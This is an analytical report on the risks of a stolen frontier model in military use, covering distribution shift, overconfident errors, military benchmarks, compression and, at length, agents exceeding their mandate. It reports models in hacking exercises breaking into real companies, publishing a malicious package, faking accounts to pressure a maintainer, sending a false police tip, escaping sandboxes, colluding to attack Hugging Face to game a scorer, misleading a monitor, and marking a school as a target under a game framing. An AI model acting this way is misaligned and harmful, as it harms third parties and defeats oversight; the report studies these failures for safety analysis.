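Skipping a test matters only if the test would have found something, and Anthropic's record on finding faults is mixed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a trial of the company's auditing methods on models whose faults the researchers already knew. A person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. But the three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, which made them easier to catch.

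The methods did worse on a fault that nobody had planted. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misbehaviour as severe as it later found in four incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. It had missed the fault because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted bounds. When it built one afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, because the program running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but this was clearly not a one-in-10,000 fault.

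A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive on a researcher's isolated computer and attacks once it reaches a real target. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In every run of Anthropic's new exercise that involved severe harm, the model treated something in its surroundings as fake, which was correct because the exercise was a simulation. The result doesn't show how often the model would cause such harm if it believed everything was real.

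Foreign governments have even less information. Under a Cold War missile treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages. Help Net Security points out that a model's weights and code give no comparable sign of what it will do in a crisis. A rival could not tell from outside whether a thief had tested its system, and the thief would struggle to prove that it had.

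A thief in a hurry would add the most risk by skipping its own military testing. If a model misreads a new sensor format in one case out of fifty, 150 realistic trials have about a 95% chance of exposing the fault, so a few days of testing could prevent many accidents. The developer's pre-release tests would have helped less, because they cover other uses and have missed serious faults even in those. Losing the developer's monitoring during use may matter more than losing those tests. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but those classifiers block offensive hacking in general, so a military hacking unit could not keep them on. It would need monitors that allow attacks on the chosen target and block attacks on anyone else. Anthropic built live monitors against escapes from test environments only after its own incidents,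 and a thief would have to develop an equivalent for real operations.

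## Errors on military data and missions the model was not trained for

A model can pass thousands of tests and still fail in use if the tests did not resemble the job. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. A stolen frontier model would face a large shift because its developer trained it mainly to write, program and answer questions for customers, while the thief may want it to read radar images, interpret military orders or identify enemy vehicles.

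### New inputs, new meanings and changed frequencies

Let *x* be what the model receives and *y* the correct answer.

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes, but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a model trained on daylight photographs may start to receive thermal images. It should still label a tank as a tank, but it has rarely seen one in a thermal image. Training on more examples of the new inputs usually helps.

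An input the model has seen many times can have a different meaning in a new setting, which changes the correct output. A pickup truck with six men in the back may be farm transport in one district and a fighting vehicle in the next. "Weapons free" could mean "without weapons" in ordinary English, but to an air-defence crew it means they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Training on more data from the old setting would only make the model more confident in the old answer, which is now wrong.

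Changed frequencies alter how common each *y* is, even if every threat and every harmless object looks just as it did in training. This is easy to overlook because the model has not become any worse at its task. Take a detector that finds 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless objects. If a share *p* of all objects are threats, the chance that an alarm is correct is

0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

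Consider the alarms from a detector that catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless objects. About 98% of them are correct when half the objects are threats, but only about 5% are correct when 1 in 1,000 is a threat. Among 100,000 objects, the detector would then find 95 of the 100 threats and flag 1,998 harmless objects, or about 21 false alarms for every real one. Yet its overall accuracy would rise from 96.5% to 98%, because nearly all the objects are now harmless and it correctly ignores 98% of those. A tester who looked only at accuracy would think the detector had improved.

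A second sensor with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's. About 69% of the objects that both flagged would then be real threats. A second copy of the same stolen model would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

### How military data differ

Much military imagery comes from sensors other than ordinary cameras. Synthetic aperture radar, for example, builds a picture from radio echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite, so it works at night and through cloud. Brightness depends on how surfaces scatter radio waves, and the whole picture is covered in a grainy pattern called speckle. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, reviewed 115 models relevant to such images. Models that had learned only from optical satellite images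 typically had limited ability on radar without further training, and could confuse what an object looks like with how it reflects radar. Labelled radar data are scarce, expensive and often restricted. Chen and colleagues say this is a large part of why language models built specially for radar do not clearly beat models trained on a mixture of satellite images.

Smaller experiments had similar results. In *SARVLM* (2025), models trained on everyday photographs or optical satellite images did poorly at matching radar images to descriptions. Models also have trouble with infrared images. Before fine-tuning, those in *MonoIR-RS* (2026) were more likely to describe infrared images in colour, as if they were ordinary photographs. Real infrared images are so scarce that the paper's dataset consists of 600,000 synthetic ones. Much of this work uses models far smaller than frontier models. A frontier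 model would probably start out more capable, but it too will have been trained on few images from another country's military sensors.

Military language is easier for a model to learn when it is public, and thousands of American doctrine documents are freely available. A foreign state that stole the model would need it to understand the terms its army uses, in that army's language, but much of that material is classified and therefore absent from the training data. Israel's alleged use of commercial models with known weaknesses in Arabic illustrates the language problem.

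Records of real combat are sparse, and future wars may not resemble past ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) contains 136 test scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, only 19 of which were wars between states. Models still did best on those 19, probably because historians and soldiers have written so much about such wars. They did worse in scenarios with insurgents who wore no uniforms, where a familiar sight such as a child or an old man may not mean what it usually does.

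Enemies also try to create conditions that a model was not trained for. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote flight software for a simulated attack drone and had 12 launches to improve it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote software that hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. The rate fell to 47% when the car drove at a steady speed and to 8% when it was painted a drab colour. No model's software could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. In a separate navigation test, every model did poorly when false GPS signals drifted slowly away from the drone's true position.

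A model wrote the code that flew these drones but did not fly them itself. Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum, since a real team would have more time, better parts and human help. But paint and false signals are cheap, and a drone that ends up 100 metres from its destination may hit something else. The developer of a stolen model would also know better than most enemies which inputs confuse it.

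### Confident answers without evidence

A person who cannot read a radar image usually says so. A language model may describe it fluently and get it wrong, partly because of how it produces text. At each step the network gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A language model's probabilities for the next word add up to 1 whatever the input, so there is always a most likely next word, even when nothing in training resembled the question. The training data contains many documents in the style of an intelligence report but may contain none that describe the radar signature of a new missile launcher, so the model can write a report on the launcher in the right style with invented content.

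Developers train models to admit ignorance, and current models often do. But models learn this from examples, so it may not carry over to unfamiliar inputs. A thief could weaken this tendency further by fine-tuning the model on thousands of military questions that all have an answer.

Such a mistake can look reasonable. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 correctly located a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 matched it to a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 mixed up the location and answered Melbourne. An analyst who saw only the answer "Wellington" could not tell that the model had matched the photograph to a better-known pub with the same name.

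Li and colleagues found something similar in their battle scenarios. When they removed information about terrain and nearby civilians but left the troop numbers, models often just compared the numbers instead of asking for more information or choosing a cautious plan. When reports contradicted each other, models tended to pick one and ignore the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality with full information, 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and 0.48 when contradictory reports had replaced 40% of it. Operators can notice missing information more easily than a false report, which looks like any other report.

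### Scores on military tests

Language models answer most questions about the published rules of war correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 three-option multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%, and even GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, scored about 90%. The test counted refusals as failures, so a model got no credit for answering "I don't know".

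A model can know a rule and still fail to notice that it applies. In *WARBENCH*, nine models drafted a plan for each scenario, and military lawyers wrote the checklists used to judge the plans. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the places where a legal constraint applied, and the Llama 4 model in 76%. A Llama 4 model had scored 94% on the *ARMOR* questions, though the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Li and colleagues found that models mostly broke the law because they failed to spot the constraint. About two thirds of the violations involved using too much force or attacking protected sites. Models that reasoned in writing before answering complied 3.8 percentage points more often on average.

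Three of the nine models tested in *WARBENCH* also acted as judges, which weakens its scores. On a sample of 27 scenarios, though, judges using the lawyers' checklists usually agreed with human experts. Li and colleagues ran the tests in early 2026, when some of the models were more than a year old. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact scores.

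*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on military material helps. The researchers trained a small open model, with 8 billion weights, on public American doctrine and then on questions and answers drawn from doctrine and defence news. Its score on 973 multiple-choice questions rose from 72% to 86%. GPT-5, with no special training, scored 92%. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers used GPT-5 to decide which questions were valid enough to keep. The material was also public, in English and largely American, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would handle another army's classified procedures.

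FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, reported a better result for military training. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI for military devices, fine-tuned an open model from OpenAI, with about 20 billion weights, on 1.6 million military records. They compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions covering infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

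A tie here means only that the difference was not statistically significant. On the cyber questions at medium effort, the small model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, but this counted as a tie because there were only 142 questions. The company keeps its questions secret for security reasons, though members of the US military can ask to audit them. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn military facts, but answering questions from manuals is easier than judging a confused battle.

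### Shrinking the model

A thief with too little hardware to run the full model can compress it by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink a model with a trillion weights from 2 terabytes to half a terabyte. The rounding changes almost every weight slightly. This makes little difference on most questions, but it can change the model's answer where two answers had nearly equal scores. The developer's tests of the full model would not show which answers had changed.

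Li and colleagues ran three small models at different levels of precision on a gaming laptop, which stood in for a computer that troops might carry. Legal compliance fell much more steeply than the quality of decisions:

| Model | Decision quality, 16-bit | Decision quality, 4-bit | Legal compliance, 16-bit | Legal compliance, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 | 0.12 | 35.0% | 12.0% |
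| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 31.0% | 7.5% |

All three models were already bad at the task before compression, and very small models have less capacity to spare, so a frontier model would probably lose less performance. *EdgeRunner 20B* also suggests this, because FitzGerald and colleagues compressed much of their model to a 4-bit format and it still performed about as well as GPT-5. However, OpenAI had released the original model in that format, whereas a thief might have to compress a model that its developer never meant to run that way. The thief could measure the effect of compression by rerunning its tests on the compressed version, but a team in a hurry might test only the full model in a data centre and then deploy the compressed one.

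### Willingness and accuracy in the Vals AI study

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published the best-known test of commercial models as target finders. The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). It mainly measured whether the models were willing to find targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) states that the researchers did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict.

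One exercise asked models to mark targets in drone images, mostly taken from a computer-generated battlefield in eastern Ukraine. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reported that about half the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, and almost all did so when told it was for a game. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target 6% of the time normally and 92% of the time when told it was playing a video game. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In another exercise, models reported whether they could see people in drone images, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. Most models kept reporting after seeing images of the casualties.

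The third exercise used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike in February 2026 hit the school and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials under an ordinary request, and in 72% when the researchers presented the task as a game. Three OpenAI models never marked it under the ordinary request, but did so in 28% to 41% of trials under the game version.

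Most of the willingness results matter little for a thief, who can remove refusals by fine-tuning. The Minab results are more worrying. Opus 5.5 marked the school about equally often whether or not it was told the task was a game, so reluctance to help probably didn't decide its answer. It may have mistaken the school for part of the complex, or recognised it as a school and marked it anyway. Vals AI did not set out to distinguish between these explanations. Whatever kept the OpenAI models from marking the school stopped working once they were told it was a game. If that was their refusal training, a thief who removed it would also remove a protection against errors.

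According to EconoTimes, Vals AI considered general-purpose models currently impractical for live targeting, because they respond too slowly and drones carry too little computing power. It was more concerned that someone could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train a small targeting system on the labels. A thief could do the same with a stolen model. If the large model labelled schools as barracks, the small one would learn the same error, and its operators might never know where it came from.

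### The argument of *Mind the Gap* and the reply to it

The case against using commercial models for this work predates these tests. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued that policymakers' focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons led them to neglect surveillance and targeting, where armed forces were already using AI. They cited three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and, by the paper's account, contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. None of these is a general-purpose model, but the paper treats them as a precedent for what happens when an army acts on error-prone predictions about people.

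Khlaaf and colleagues had two main objections to replacing such systems with commercial models. Commercial training data contain a great deal of personal information, which could help an army to find and track people. Safety engineers also normally require records of the data and human labour that went into a military system, and nobody can trace all of these for a commercial model. The researchers concluded that military AI might have to be kept separate from commercial models altogether, but acknowledged that a model built only for the military would be inaccurate too. The objection about records applies even more strongly to a thief, who may have none of the developer's records.

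They also wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from. This generalisation holds less well for frontier models, which have learned from such varied data that far fewer tasks are wholly new to them than to a detector trained on ten types of vehicle. Anthropic asked models to work out where 6,000 outdoor and other everyday photographs had been taken. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for champions of an online geography game on a similar task with different images. Results were similar for photographs from after the models' training data ended, so the models were not simply remembering the pictures. But Mythos Preview placed only 24% of the photographs within a kilometre, which is useful for an investigation but far too imprecise for a strike.

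Fine-tuning closes part of the remaining gap, as the *SALUTE* and *EdgeRunner* results show for military knowledge and the *MonoIR-RS* results show for infrared images. Giving the model access to documents closes more of it. FitzGerald and colleagues describe a system that searches a library for relevant passages, gives them to the model with the question, and links the user to the sources. This suits jargon and classified procedures because the thief can supply its own manuals without retraining the model, and an officer can check the quoted passage.

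Neither remedy helps much when the frequency of threats changes. If 1 object in 1,000 is a threat, the detector described earlier would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to below 0.1% for even half its alarms to be correct. A single image does not show how common threats are, and their frequency may change overnight when a war starts. Documents cannot explain a new meaning until somebody has noticed it and written it down, so the first weeks of a conflict are the most dangerous. Documents also cannot show the model how a new weapon appears on radar if the thief has no images of it. Deception is the hardest problem to fix by training, because an enemy who sees which decoys work can keep changing them.

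## Agents that go beyond their orders

An agent may read all its data correctly and still exceed its mandate, which is what the people it acts for meant it to do. For example, it may fail to reach its assigned target and break into a stranger's computer instead. Several leading models did this to real companies in 2026, during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had ordered the models to attack and had switched off cyber safeguards, so these incidents are the closest public evidence of how a stolen model might behave in a military hacking unit.

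### Permission, instruction and intent

Suppose a commander tells a hacking agent to "disrupt the enemy's fuel supply". The commander wants one armoured division to run short of diesel during a ten-day offensive. A human officer would probably guess that civilian petrol stations should keep working, that neutral companies are off limits, and that the effect should end when the offensive does. None of this is in the order. Technicians have given the agent an internet connection, a collection of stolen passwords and the ability to run any command on the machines it controls.

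The agent's permissions are what its software and passwords let it do. Its instructions are the words of the order, and its mandate is what the commander meant. These can give different answers about the same action:

| Possible action | Do its permissions allow it? | Does it fit the order's wording? | Did the commander mean it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scramble the division's delivery schedules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
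| Stop card payments at every petrol station in the country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Break into a neutral shipping company that carries the enemy's diesel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Take money from a stranger's account to rent more computers | Yes | No | No |
| Shut the pumps at the division's depot, which has no outside connection | No | Yes | Yes |

Trouble is most likely to start at the depot. The commander would welcome an attack on it, but the agent cannot get in, and it could easily take several other actions that the commander would forbid. Giving up would mean failing but staying within its mandate. If the agent keeps looking for ways to cut the fuel supply, it will soon be choosing among the forbidden actions.

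A small real case shows the same gap between wording and intent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models acted on live websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. This broke no explicit rule, but nobody at Anthropic meant the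 model to make up a sighting. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

### Mistakes, recklessness and other goals

An agent can exceed its orders because it is wrong about what they cover, a mistake that better information would prevent. For example, it might attack a tanker company in a neutral country because the company has almost the same name as the enemy's supplier.

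A reckless agent keeps to its task but disregards harm it could foresee. If it can't enter the depot, it might plant malicious code in a program that fuel companies use worldwide, hoping the depot will install it. Better information would help less here, because the agent already has reason to expect the damage and goes ahead anyway.

An agent may also pursue a goal other than the one in its orders. An agent ordered to stop deliveries might forge evidence that they had stopped if its training rewarded reports of success. In earlier simulations, Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, though it has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

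These causes can overlap. An agent determined to finish its task may find reasons to believe that a forbidden target is allowed, so that its recklessness causes its mistake about scope. Anthropic changed its interpretation of its own incidents on this point.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

All four Anthropic incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and did not limit where it could look for the flag. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines with access to the internet. The models ran without cyber safeguards but still had their safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in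 our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found the fourth in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers all four and reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

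Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the exercise's fictional company and came across a real company with a nearly identical name. This happened in four runs. In the worst, the model downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted an account. It recognised that the site was real but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. When Anthropic's researchers later inserted questions into the transcript, the model claimed in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. The model made a careless mistake about the scope of the exercise, since a single question was enough to expose it.

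In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made the target of its exercise unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. Between attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model used up its token allowance.

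An internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost access to its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet. It wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning about whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, mistook some neighbouring machines for other contestants' machines, and broke into one company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

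Anthropic regards the Mythos 5 incident as the most worrying. A document in the exercise told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and wait for its target to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the repository was simulated.

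The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model had no information about the company when it published the package. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

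### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to model misalignment. It had wrongly told the models they had no internet access, and they had "arguably reasonably" believed that what they found was simulated. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew were involved, had stopped on its own.

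By September Anthropic had changed its assessment. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now blamed the models' "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and their "recklessness", meaning that they were willing to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still held that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as planned.

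One reason for the change was an experiment in which researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received from the computers it was using, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly described what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions, and as simulated in 72%. This comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the original's prompt said it was in a simulation, and even a fair-minded reader would have interpreted ambiguous signs differently after reading that.

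The change in the model's answers over time is harder to explain. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero, even though it had since received more evidence that the systems were real. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain the fall.

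### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic also tested what would have stopped the models. In a resampling experiment, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something in it, and have the model continue it many times. If the model behaves differently than it does when continuing the unedited transcript, the change probably caused the difference. The method has weaknesses. In the longer replays, another Claude model had to make up the computers' responses, and the model under test was continuing a transcript in which it had already been misbehaving.

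| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added clues that the internet was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the task's scope just before the next action | Stopped in 90% of replays |
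| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | Still accessed its site in 67%, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner on the site forbidding access | Accessed it in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | Never accessed it |
| Research model | Allowed it to quit without penalty if the exercise broke | Quit every time within four turns of losing its target |

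The clues changed what Mythos 5 wrote but hardly changed its actions. Just before it committed to the package, they raised the share of replays in which it noted that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so further proof made no difference, but it responded strongly to a sign that it lacked permission.

The reminder of scope wore off quickly. In what Anthropic calls a "momentum effect," a few turns of the model's own activity could outweigh an instruction that it had obeyed in other replays. An agent may take thousands of turns in a single session, so a limit stated only at the start may have little influence by the end.

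The replays also weaken the reassurance that Anthropic drew from the research model in July. When researchers restarted the model at the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The original outcome may have been lucky, although a model with several such chances to stop might still do so eventually.

In a separate incident in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, which AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure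 its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this incident offline in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary that an agent relies on when the full record of its work grows too long, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that indicated the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

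The model gave the right answer when asked, so ignorance cannot explain this result. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They point out that a real operator would usually put such a ban in the main instructions, where a model might follow it more reliably. Their evidence also depends heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how the models reach decisions.

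Biased reasoning can mislead supervisors too. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself a language model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about half. An officer who supervises an agent by reading its explanations could be misled in the same way.

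### How often models do this

Seven runs are too few to show how common the behaviour is. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise in which Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs. In three quarters of the Mythos 5 runs with severe harm, the model treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The newer models reached such conclusions less often, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm.

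Järviniemi and colleagues ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, each of which named a permitted target. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
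| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Opus 5 did far better in this test than in Anthropic's exercise, but Anthropic also counted faking an identity or deceiving a person as severe harm. The exact rates depend on each test's design, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in the field. Mythos 5's last place in both tests is more informative.

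The low rates for the newest Claude models may be partly due to their ability to recognise when their behaviour is being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but its successors did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The reasons models gave for holding back are still informative. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly cited scope or harm, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so Mythos 5 might attack more often where attacking is easier.

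Some models also tried to break out of closed environments without being told to attack anything. In simulated software and data work that they could not finish from inside the environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The October report on real websites describes milder behaviour of the same kind. Claude submitted forms when it should not have, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking exercises.

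### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident in July involved far more agents. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that the company had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of offensive hacking, with reduced refusals of cyber requests and no direct internet access. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

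Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they inferred that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser aim. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

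Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that the models in both companies' incidents had stayed focused on their assigned evaluations instead of pursuing goals of their own. That fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. The Claude models were still trying to capture the flag, but many of the OpenAI agents had stopped trying to solve their assigned problem and were pursuing only the score that a solution would have earned. Some even risked failing their own task to obtain information for the others. The investigators did not describe any larger goal, but getting a passing score is a different goal from the one OpenAI had set.

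A commander could run into the same problem. If a hacking unit rates its agents by confirmed reports of damage, an agent that cannot damage the enemy's fuel may start falsifying the reports instead. Having hundreds of agents also offered little protection against a bad idea from one of them. Of the 533 active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

### Whether a thief's agents would behave the same way

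Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A military hacking unit would give that instruction, and would run the model for hours at a time, without the developer's filters, on networks the unit only partly knew.

The thief would be worse off in one respect. Unmistakable notice that a target was real stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, and had a similar effect on the research model. The notice worked because these models were still somewhat reluctant to harm real systems. A hacking unit has no use for that reluctance and would probably try to remove it by fine-tuning. Unless the unit trained the model to respect some other limit, such as a list of permitted targets, it would lose one of the few things that had stopped these agents.

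The thief would have one advantage, because an agent that knows it is at war cannot excuse an attack by calling the target simulated, which was the justification Mythos 5 relied on most. But this would not prevent the error Opus 4.7 made. That model knew the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and had the right name. An agent looking for the enemy's fuel supplier could easily make the same assumption about a neutral supplier.

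A thief benefits from the better results of newer models only if it steals one of them. A stolen copy of Mythos 5 would keep its faults, and later models are not always safer. In Anthropic's exercise, four older Claude models did severe harm in 21% to 39% of runs, far less often than Mythos 5. In the British test, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 suggests that a thief could also make a good model worse. The company had prepared impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete them. It left these tasks out of the final version's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and its employees found the resulting model much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. A military that wants a persistent agent would also be tempted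 to leave out such tasks.

Badly designed training can do more damage. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit loopholes in its tasks, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. A thief that rewarded its agents for results without checking how they got them could accidentally produce similar behavior.

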